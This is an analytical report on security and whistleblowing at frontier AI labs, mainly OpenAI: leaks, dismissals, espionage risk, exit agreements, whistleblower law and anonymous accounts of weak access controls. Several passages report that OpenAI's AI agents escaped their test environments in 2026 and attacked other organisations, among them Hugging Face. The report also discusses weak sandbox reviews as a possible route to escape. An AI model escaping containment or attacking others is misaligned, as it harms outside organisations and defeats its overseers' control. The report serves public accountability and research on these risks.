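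Bourgeois said of his concerns that "this did not lead to his separation". Her statement and his account can both be true if OpenAI regards the leak as the cause of the dismissal and thinks it warned him for going over his managers' heads, regardless of what the memo said. But if he would have kept his job without the warning, most people would say the memo contributed to his dismissal. The HR warning and any notes from the dismissal meeting would probably settle the matter, but neither side has published them.

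Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that OpenAI's best argument was that he had gone outside the chain of command. But Patel found that argument odd, since the board was meant to check that OpenAI kept to its mission and needed information to do so.

Several things count in Aschenbrenner's favour. His account is detailed and includes facts that reflect badly on him. He said OpenAI had promoted him a few months before dismissing him, and that he gave up nearly $1 million in shares because he would not sign the agreement that came with them. OpenAI's public response about the dismissal is one sentence long.

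However, he is the only source for what people said to him in those meetings. He had refused to sign the staff letter calling for Altman's return and questioned the company's dealings with authoritarian states, so managers had other reasons to want him gone. He gave the interview while launching an investment firm and publishing a series of essays on the same subject.

His defence on the leak is also in tension with his main complaint. Under the strict controls he favoured, an employee could not have emailed his thoughts on security to three outsiders. If this was normal practice at OpenAI, as he said, his own conduct is a small piece of evidence that the company handled information loosely. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers who were also accused of leaking (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

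### The espionage argument

Aschenbrenner published his *Situational Awareness* essays on the day the interview came out. The one on security, *Lock down the labs*, is the closest public substitute for the memo, although he wrote it after leaving and for a different audience.

He thought the weights mattered less in the short term than Saunders's testimony might suggest. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not do China much good, but that a state that copied an AGI would get the result of all the money and work that went into it. He expected weights to become critical in a few years, and said labs had to start securing them early because the necessary hardware and data centres would take years to develop. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, likewise told the Times in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm.

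Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets were the urgent problem. He estimated that better methods made training about 3.2 times more efficient each year (half an order of magnitude). The eight-month halving time mentioned earlier gives about 2.8, so his figure is reasonable. At his rate, two years of secrets are worth ten times the computing power, and four years a hundred times. He estimated that American chip export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, an increase that one year of stolen methods would cancel.

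He also expected the labs to find a new approach to training soon, because they were running out of text to train on. He thought a rival that could not steal this approach might be unable to make further progress.

He wrote that thousands of people across the labs knew the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He said the labs kept documents on online services that were easy to hack, staff talked at parties, and anyone could look through the office windows. He added that a Chinese lab could offer an employee $100 million to change sides. He gave no source for his figure of thousands, and he had worked at only one of the labs.

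He proposed improving security in two stages. The labs could first copy quantitative trading firms, which often keep their methods secret for years even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab needed the full details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor closely. Later, once China made AI its top intelligence priority, he thought only a project with government help would be secure enough, with data centres cut off from the internet, security clearances, and a rule that more than one person must approve any code before it runs. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even a crash programme by a private company would probably fail to keep the weights from China.

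Like Saunders, Aschenbrenner said that the labs would not accept the delay that security causes, but he attributed this to competition. He said that a lab that slows down by 10 per cent on its own falls behind its rivals. If every lab slowed down by that much, the United States would keep 90 per cent of its progress as a lead over China, but it would keep none of it if China stole everything.

The argument does not depend on the extreme assumption of total theft. Suppose that China steals a share *s* of American progress, and that good security would stop all of the theft but slow progress by 10 per cent. The country keeps a lead of 1 − *s* without security and 0.9 with it, so security is worth the delay whenever *s* is above 10 per cent. If security stops only half the theft, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The 10 per cent slowdown is the weaker assumption. He offered no evidence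 for it, and the isolated data centres and clearances of his second stage might slow progress far more.

### From "could steal" to "has stolen"

Aschenbrenner argued at length that an attempt at theft by a state would succeed, and told Patel that theft would be "really trivial" for China. But even if success were certain, the chance that a state has stolen something would be no higher than the chance that one has tried.

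He wrote much less about attempts, and some of it suggests that the most serious attempts and losses were still to come. He took some reassurance from the fact that China's leaders were probably not yet convinced that AGI was near, and so were not yet making their most extreme efforts. He predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China "in the next 12-24 months". Elsewhere he wrote as if the leaks were already happening.

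The essay's boldest statement is a quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that he assumed China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code.

Harris and Harris write that Chinese agents have "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, and that according to people inside the labs, states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. They do not name a model, a lab or a date, or explain how these people knew. In support they list public cases that include phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a theft of trade secrets from Google and the theft of a Microsoft security key, but none of these is a theft of weights. They also quote a former OpenAI researcher who believed the company's leaders knew China had probably got in, but who said this was a guess and that he had no direct knowledge.

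Aschenbrenner's example of a completed theft was the Google case. A judge later upheld the engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Headlines can also blur the distinction Toner drew between distillation and taking the model itself. *China Stole OpenAI Secrets, Experts Say* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) is based on an OpenAI memo about distillation, in which accounts linked to employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek got round OpenAI's restrictions to use its models.

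The period in Aschenbrenner's prediction ended in June 2026, so it should be possible to test. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models now score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Successful espionage would produce a gap this small, but ordinary competition could too. 80,000 Hours credits Chinese companies with real inventiveness, and DeepSeek in particular with getting more out of fewer chips. Distillation may also have helped.

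Patel had raised this problem in the interview, saying that rival teams often invent the same thing at about the same time. He mentioned a Soviet scientist who told his superiors he could improve on the American atomic bomb design, but they ordered him to copy it. He asked why Chinese engineers would manage the hard work of large-scale training but fail to find the next method. Aschenbrenner began by saying he didn't know, then pointed to Germany's wartime nuclear programme, which rejected graphite as a reactor material because of faulty measurements, while Enrico Fermi in the United States kept his better ones unpublished. The example shows that one well-kept secret can mislead a rival for years, but not that rivals usually need to steal.

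His case therefore offers strong evidence of vulnerability but little evidence of theft. Someone did take algorithmic secrets from OpenAI in early 2023, which shows that such a theft was possible there at the time, but OpenAI believed the thief was a private individual. No one has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier lab's weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because, as many of RAND's experts noted, such attacks rarely become public.

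### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

The HR officer's reported remark raises an objection separate from how OpenAI treated Aschenbrenner. Warnings about Chinese espionage can turn into suspicion of Chinese colleagues, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Harris and Harris show how easily this can happen. They call insider threats a big problem because, they say, a large share of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals and China is known to use people with family or financial ties to the mainland, including American citizens.

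Such suspicion also causes practical problems. The Star notes that federal and California law forbid OpenAI from refusing to hire people because of their nationality. By some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Knight told the Times that OpenAI needed "the best and brightest minds", and that this brought some risks the company would have to work out. According to 80,000 Hours, more and more of China's top researchers already stay there to work. A lab that made its Chinese staff feel unwelcome would lead more of them to work in China, and they would take what they remembered with them even if they stole no files.

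The usual reply is that the worry is about a government's conduct, not anyone's ancestry. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, called it "totally absurd" to describe Aschenbrenner's warning as racist or unconstructive. That is hard to judge without the memo. Nothing in the public record shows whether it was closer to a request for tighter controls on everyone, which would deserve thezvi's defence, or to a list of colleagues with Chinese names, which would not.

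The essay is closer to a request for controls on everyone. Aschenbrenner, who grew up in Germany, wrote that "anyone" with the secrets in their head could be recruited, and he wanted everyone who held them to be vetted and monitored. Rules that apply to everyone can still burden some people more than others. Security clearance investigators look closely at foreign relatives, so an engineer with parents in Shanghai would face more questions than one with parents in Ohio, and might lose the job despite doing nothing wrong.

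Aschenbrenner also told Patel that China threatens people's families to make them cooperate, which is a reason to treat staff with relatives there as possible victims. Limiting how much any employee can copy would help protect these staff, because a spy gains little by threatening someone who cannot get the file out. It would also not require the lab to judge who is loyal. But copying limits would not protect what researchers remember. To protect algorithmic secrets, a lab would still need to vet individuals, and Toner asked Congress to clarify the law on such vetting.

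## Open letters, public statements and the limits on what departing staff may say

On 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner published his essays, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind released the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Saunders signed it three months before he testified to the Senate. The letter is mainly about whether current and former employees could speak at all. That complaint is relevant to most public statements about security at the labs, which tend to be short and give few details.

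### Who signed *A Right to Warn*

The letter gives each signatory's employer and whether they still worked there, but not their job.

| Employer | Left, named | Left, anonymous | Still there, named | Still there, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the letter's 13 signatories were former employees. The four who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped organise the letter, told the New York Times that the four feared retaliation, in a story the NZ Herald republished. That story reports nine OpenAI signatories, but the letter lists 11, and TIME also reports 11.

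Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. His earlier job at Anthropic was the letter's only connection with that company, and nobody signed from Meta or xAI. The signatories addressed all advanced AI companies, but most of their first-hand knowledge was about OpenAI.

Six of the 13 signatories are anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask them what they worked on or what they could have seen. The letter also does not show whether any of the named signatories had ever worked on security.

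### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding money or shares a person had already earned. It would set up a verifiably anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would also let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, it would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other processes had failed.

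The signatories said staff should remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed, and accepted that staff should then use that process first.

These principles are hard to apply to weak protection of model weights. An employee who publishes an unfixed hole in the access controls shows thieves where it is, and so could cause the theft they fear. People who find software flaws face the same problem. They usually tell the maker privately and publish once the flaw is fixed or a deadline has passed. The letter's last principle is similar but has no deadline. The signatories also did not say who decides that the other processes have failed, so a company and an employee could disagree about this for a long time.

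Much of what outsiders want to know would be of little use to someone trying to steal model weights. A former employee could say when a weakness existed, roughly how many people could have exploited it, whether managers knew and whether anyone fixed it, without explaining how it worked.

### The one phrase that reaches security

The letter contains none of this. Its only words that touch on security are "the adequacy of their protective measures". The phrase most naturally covers every kind of safeguard, including the training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with weapons, and access controls on the weights are at most one part of it. The signatories claimed only that companies have information about how adequate these measures are and cannot all be relied on to share it, which would be true even of a company with excellent security. The letter is therefore not evidence that OpenAI guarded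 its weights badly. That claim comes from Saunders's later testimony.

### Were the signatories too vague?

Reporters immediately noticed the lack of detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, and complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their broad fears to specific products and decisions. The columnist preferred Aschenbrenner's essays as a fuller account of the problem.

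The only specific complaint Platformer found was one Kokotajlo had made to the Times. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a joint safety board, and some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand and had nothing to do with theft, but he had named a company, a country and a year, and Microsoft had to answer him on each point. OpenAI could answer the rest of the group's charges by saying it was proud of its track record and welcomed "rigorous debate".

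The signatories wrote in the letter that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Platformer accepted this as one possible reason the charges seemed so thin.

The defence is reasonable but incomplete. Only three months later, Saunders made a claim about GPT-4 to the Senate that went further than the letter, yet revealed nothing that would help a thief. He may have felt safer speaking to Congress than to the public. The letter's format probably mattered too, because 13 people from two companies could hardly have vouched together for a weakness that perhaps two or three of them had seen.

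Readers also can't tell from a vague statement alone whether the person who made it is bound to secrecy or has little to report. Confidentiality is a reason not to count the missing details against the signatories, but it is not a substitute for those details.

### Leike, DePue and Kokotajlo

Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, did not sign the letter. He had left the company a few weeks before, and wrote in a series of public posts about his departure that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In the same thread, he listed subjects he thought OpenAI should spend much more effort on. Security was first, and confidentiality was a separate item further down.

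Leike had been closer to OpenAI's leadership than Saunders or Aschenbrenner, so his view of the company's priorities deserves some weight. But he gave security only a single word and did not say what was wrong with it. His complaint was about effort, and a company can put too little effort into security for the models it expects to build while protecting its present ones tolerably well. He also joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. Because the three men worked together, their agreement about OpenAI's security is weaker evidence than agreement among people from different parts of the company.

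Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He added that moving fast mattered more to them than being secure, "even from our greatest national adversaries". Reuters quoted the post in a story that NDTV carried.

DePue's wording is close to what Saunders told the Senate about "research velocity". DePue may have picked up the idea from Saunders, but he stayed at OpenAI for two years after Saunders left, so he could see whether it was still true. His post somewhat supports the claim that OpenAI put speed first, and suggests that it continued to do so after the departures of 2024. He did not describe a weakness or say how many people could copy the weights. Like Saunders, he made his claim about the leaders of the whole industry, most of whom he had not worked for.

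When Reuters asked about employees' concerns in general, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Her statement is compatible with DePue's post, because a company can spend heavily on security and still refuse measures that would slow its researchers down.

In September 2026, the New York Times asked Kokotajlo about a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. He said that "it seems like they had very bad security", along with sloppy training that made the models inclined to behave this way, and that other AI companies were not much better (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*).

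Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April 2024, more than two years before these incidents, and his words "it seems like" acknowledged that he was judging from outside. He was also talking about keeping a running agent inside its test environment, which is a different problem from keeping people away from the weights, though both depend on barriers inside the company's network. An agent's test environment typically holds the tools and files for its task, while the model runs on other servers. An escape shows that one barrier failed and gives some reason to doubt the others, but it does not show that anyone could have copied the model.

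Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took all security reports seriously and conceded that it saw "a need to move faster" in improving its security practices.

### Two statements that leave weights out

The theft of model weights plays little part in the two best-known staff statements of 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Greek site Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* translates a passage about gaining time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. None of the passages quoted in these reports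 mentions weight theft.

Staff who wanted to accuse their managers of neglecting security would be unlikely to do so in a letter those managers were also signing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories included senior executives, among them Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures and says that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text.

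Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than any earlier resignation in this history. His post on X had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives", according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

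His thread is about AI systems that improve themselves and escape control. He predicted that such systems would soon be able to hack anything, but he did not mention the security of model weights. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated the thread at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would cut corners in the future. He said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of China" inside the industry, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Aschenbrenner and Saunders, by contrast, had cited the danger of Chinese theft as a reason for the labs to accept delay. Both accounts can be accurate, since a company may cite a foreign rival when it argues for speed but disregard that rival when its security team asks for a slower process.

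Pre-training produces the weights, so Coxon may well have known how easily staff could copy them. But readers can infer little from his silence on the subject, because he was explaining why he had resigned, and he resigned for a different reason. He probably also owed both companies a duty of confidentiality, which would have restricted him more in describing their access controls than in giving his opinion that AI might kill everyone.

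Staff who stayed at the labs spoke with similar freedom that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Such an opinion can embarrass a company without revealing how its systems work. Saying which engineers can read a certain file may be far less alarming, but it discloses a fact about the company's defences.

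### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI staff received much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, as they work. Until May 2024, the standard paperwork for departing staff included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested, according to the Times story in the NZ Herald.

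Kokotajlo refused. He said his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose all of it.

After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the terms. The company promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees who had signed it.

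The clause could have kept people quiet even if, as OpenAI says, the company never took anyone's equity. A former engineer with a million dollars at stake had no way of knowing that the company would not act. The clause was also broad enough to cover a remark as mild as "security was not prioritized", which discloses no secret.

Leike's posts, *A Right to Warn*, Aschenbrenner's interview and Saunders's testimony all came between May 2024, the month of the Vox report, and September 2024. This timing is consistent with the clause having mattered. It is equally consistent with another explanation reported by the Times, that the departures of Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in the same weeks had spurred other former staff to speak out.

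Equity can also influence people who have signed nothing, because holding it gives them a financial reason to keep quiet about a lab's weaknesses, particularly when the lab is about to go public. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain" from a higher valuation. He kept his equity in OpenAI but criticised that company just as sharply.

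Kokotajlo described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was fit to publish.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets after 2024

OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause but kept its confidentiality agreements. After May 2024, a former engineer could call the company's security poor without risking her equity, but she might still break her contract by explaining why. This may be one reason the statements by named former employees are mostly judgements about priorities.

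In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the company had made staff seek its permission before giving information to federal regulators and give up their right to government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make disclosures. The complaint did not allege that the company's security was weak.

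The SEC's rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible breaches of securities law. Telling investors that model weights are well protected when they are not could be such a breach, though poor protection alone is not. This matters more now that the labs are preparing to go public. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, that OpenAI is preparing one, and that both will have to disclose their risks in a prospectus. An engineer who knows that a prospectus misdescribes who can copy the weights would have a possible breach to report to the SEC.

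Trade-secret law applies regardless of the terms of an employee's contract. A company's training methods and the design of its internal systems can qualify as trade secrets, and a former employee who discloses them can face a lawsuit or, in serious cases, prosecution. A flaw in access controls is less obviously a trade secret, but it is hard to describe accurately without describing the system around it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only when their purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. This exception does not cover an engineer who thinks the defences are legal but dangerously weak.

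The same Act protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a former employee who was sued could present evidence of the company's poor security in open court. That may make a company hesitate to sue, although the former employee would need money and courage to rely on this defense.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that all three worked on safety and that the alleged breaches included sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

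All three staffers had recently posted about the dangers of AI. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak wrote on 11 September, about three weeks before he lost his job, that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that the company allowed him to say so.

The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's board and its safety oversight bodies. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives their side. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to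 the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in the researchers' letter. They said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the further breach, because they preferred to keep employment matters private.

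As in Aschenbrenner's case, the public cannot check either side's account, because OpenAI has not described the material and the researchers may not be free to. Like these researchers, Aschenbrenner had sent a document to outsiders after removing what he thought was sensitive, and said that such sharing was normal. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported in 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed a second researcher with him, Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Including the three in 2026, OpenAI has accused five researchers with links to safety work of leaking.

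One explanation is that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules to remove critics. Another is that safety researchers break these rules more often because they work with outside experts and evaluators, while engineers who speed up training runs have little reason to email anyone outside the company. No one can judge between these explanations until OpenAI shows how it treated similar lapses by other staff.

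Nothing in the published accounts of the dismissals concerns the theft of model weights, but the dismissals are likely to affect what other staff disclose. The three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff and the public about their departure had discouraged open discussion of safety. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over material from which they believed they had removed sensitive information will probably be less willing to tell an outsider about weak access controls, even if OpenAI's reasons were good. Yet firm rules about sensitive information are also part of what Aschenbrenner and others had demanded, and a lab that protects its algorithmic secrets properly will make it harder for staff to give evidence about how it protects anything else.

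### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation against people who report specified kinds of wrongdoing or danger through specified channels. In 2024 the open letter *A Right to Warn* called ordinary protections insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. The signatories' lawyer, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, made the same point to the Times. OpenAI replied that staff could use an anonymous integrity hotline. Reporting a weakness to a company-run hotline may get it fixed, but does not inform people outside the company.

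California has since narrowed the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The Act forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

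Whether weak protection of weights would violate the Act depends largely on what the company has promised. The Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. If a company states in its framework that only a small team can copy its weights, and an engineer discovers that hundreds of people can, the company has broken the law and she can report it. If the company had made only modest, vague commitments, the same access might not violate the Act.

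She would then have to argue that the weakness posed a catastrophic risk, meaning that someone could steal the model and use it to help kill dozens of people. That would have been hard to argue about GPT-4, but it becomes easier as models become more capable.

The Act's own protection also covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who happens to find a wrongly set permission might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees too, but mainly when they report illegal conduct, so the researcher would again need to show that the company had broken its published framework or some other law.

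New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans, but leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labour law. That law protects current and former employees who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers a wider range of people than SB 53, but someone reporting security that is weak but lawful would have to meet much the same test of danger.

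The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report any security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means, whether or not the lapse is illegal. It was still a bill at the end of that year. Saunders's claim about GPT-4 fits its description of a lapse almost exactly. The bill would cover reports made to Congress, as Saunders did when he went to the Senate, to federal officials or to a superior inside the company, but not the same information published on X.

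## Anonymous accounts given to reporters, 2024 to 2026

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to officials or to their own managers. Employees who take security complaints to a newspaper have less protection and usually ask the reporter to withhold their names. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

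Most of what unnamed people have said about OpenAI's security comes from three sets of interviews. Reuters published the newest on 3 November 2026, in a story that AsiaOne ran in Singapore as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The New York Times published the investigation by Frenkel and colleagues on 29 September 2026. Harris and Harris, who are consultants, not reporters, released theirs in April 2025 through their firm, Gladstone AI.

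Some of the complaints are about containment, which means keeping a model under test from getting into other systems. Others are about theft of the company's knowledge or technology.

| Complaint about OpenAI | Who made it | What was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects | Five people, to Reuters | Company secrets |
| A determined intruder could find research documents on Slack and GitHub | Five people, to Reuters | Company secrets |
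| Internal tools, including test environments, had no regular security reviews | Three people, to Reuters | Company secrets, and perhaps containment |
| OpenAI did not properly monitor its newest models during tests | Two employees, in emails the Times saw | Mainly containment |
| Software for managing day-to-day safety might have vulnerabilities | Employees, in messages the Times saw | Unclear |
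| Two flaws exposed the weights of the company's most valuable model | One former researcher, to Gladstone | Model weights |

### What people told Reuters

Five people "familiar with the matter" told Reuters that some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily.

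Reuters did not date these conversations. Some probably took place after ChatGPT came out, since Anthropic did not release a product until 2023. Harris and Harris write that people were already giving them updates on unpublished training runs in 2020, when they were independent researchers, which offers a little first-hand support for the early date. They do not name the labs, although they mention having friends at OpenAI that year.

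Saunders did not tell the Senate whether anyone had reported the weaknesses he described. Reuters' sources said that staff complained about how widely information was available, and that some of these complaints reached the board. Reuters does not report that anyone warned the board about engineers copying model weights.

The most concrete complaint was that OpenAI's monorepo exposed even sensitive projects to people who did not work on them. Companies often keep their code in one repository so that engineers can reuse each other's work and fix a shared component once. OpenAI's repository was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material, according to NDTV's copy of the story. The same access is therefore more dangerous than it used to be.

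Neither Reuters nor OpenAI said how many people could read the code. If most engineers could, the number would be in the hundreds. Saunders also gave a figure in the hundreds, but he was counting people who could have stolen GPT-4.

The five also said that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. One source agreed with OpenAI that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. This makes that source somewhat more believable, because someone who only wanted to damage the company would have had little reason to mention it. It also means that part of the complaint is about the past.

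Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers stress-test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. The three were worried about outside attacks. A careless change to a sandbox could also make it easier for the model inside to escape, but Reuters does not link any of the 2026 escapes to such a change.

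### What OpenAI said in reply

OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains only part of its code and no critical details of its models, including the weights. On the internal tools, it said it now conducts regular security reviews and has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer.

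Very little of this contradicts the complaints, because the sources mostly described OpenAI's past practices and the company mostly described its current ones. OpenAI came close to conceding that it once did not review its tools when it said that it "now" does. Stuckey joined in October 2024, eight months after Saunders resigned and six months after OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, so his record is not evidence against what either man said about his own time there.

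The statement about weights is the most important part of the reply, and Reuters' sources said nothing to dispute it. But it rules out only one storage location. OpenAI did not say how many employees can read the weights where they are now, or whether it kept them out of the monorepo in 2023. It also said only that "much of" the most sensitive work is in separate repositories, which leaves an unknown amount in the shared one.

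### What this adds to the GPT-4 claim

The Reuters account supports what Saunders implied, that many people had access to OpenAI's code and research, that staff thought the company put speed ahead of security, and that its leaders had heard complaints. Reuters does not report that anyone it interviewed said engineers could copy GPT-4.

Even so, a company that is lax about who reads its code may also be lax about protecting its weights. The code can also show where a system stores its files and how it checks permissions, which might help an engineer find the kind of vulnerability Saunders described.

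But a company that cannot protect everything may sensibly put its strictest controls on the weights and let engineers share code. Weights are easier to centralise, as RAND points out, and sharing code helps engineers work faster. Loose control of code is therefore only weak evidence about how well a company protects its weights.

OpenAI's reply is equally weak evidence against Saunders, who spoke of engineers getting past access controls, not of weights lying in a shared repository.

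### The one unnamed account that reaches the weights

The researcher whom Harris and Harris interviewed, who had left OpenAI by then, gave an account much closer to Saunders's claim. He said he had known of several critical vulnerabilities, including one that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The published version of the report redacts what this vulnerability allowed users to do.

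He later learned of a second flaw. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had discovered it, and someone had recorded it in OpenAI's internal documentation and Slack channels. He thought it would have let any employee take model weights off the servers undetected. An employee could have used the first flaw to reach the weights and the second to get them out. He said the security teams and management had been told about the problems but did nothing for months, and he did not know whether anyone had ever fixed them.

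This account covers three points that Saunders left open: how a thief would have got the file out, whether anyone would have noticed, and whether managers knew. It also refers to written records, which an investigator with access to OpenAI's systems could look for.

The account's weakest part is the word "undetected", because the researcher could be sure of that only if he knew everything the security team was monitoring. He seems to have learned about the second flaw from other people's work. Harris and Harris give no dates, do not name the model and reproduce none of the records. They also argue for a large government effort to secure AI development, and their firm advises the US government on the subject.

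TIME's *Exclusive Report* brought the account, from an interview conducted by Gladstone, to a wider audience. TIME read a redacted copy of Gladstone's report and spoke to its authors. OpenAI told TIME that it was "not entirely clear" what the claims referred to and that they appeared outdated. Because the key words were blacked out, OpenAI had a fair reason not to be more specific. Still, a flaw that was outdated in 2025 could have been real in 2023, the period that matters for GPT-4.

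Harris and Harris add that if they had heard about these flaws, the Chinese government probably had too. That does not follow, because the researcher chose to talk to them. The Slack record would support their case better, because anyone able to read that channel, including an intruder like the one who read OpenAI's messages in early 2023, could have learned how to get the weights out. Nobody has said publicly how many people could read the channel.

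This researcher may be Saunders, who was also a former OpenAI researcher by the time the report came out. Harris and Harris give no details that would rule him out as their source. The researcher could equally be a colleague who had read the same Slack messages. If he is a different person who found out separately, his account is the best corroboration of the GPT-4 claim.

### The emails the New York Times saw

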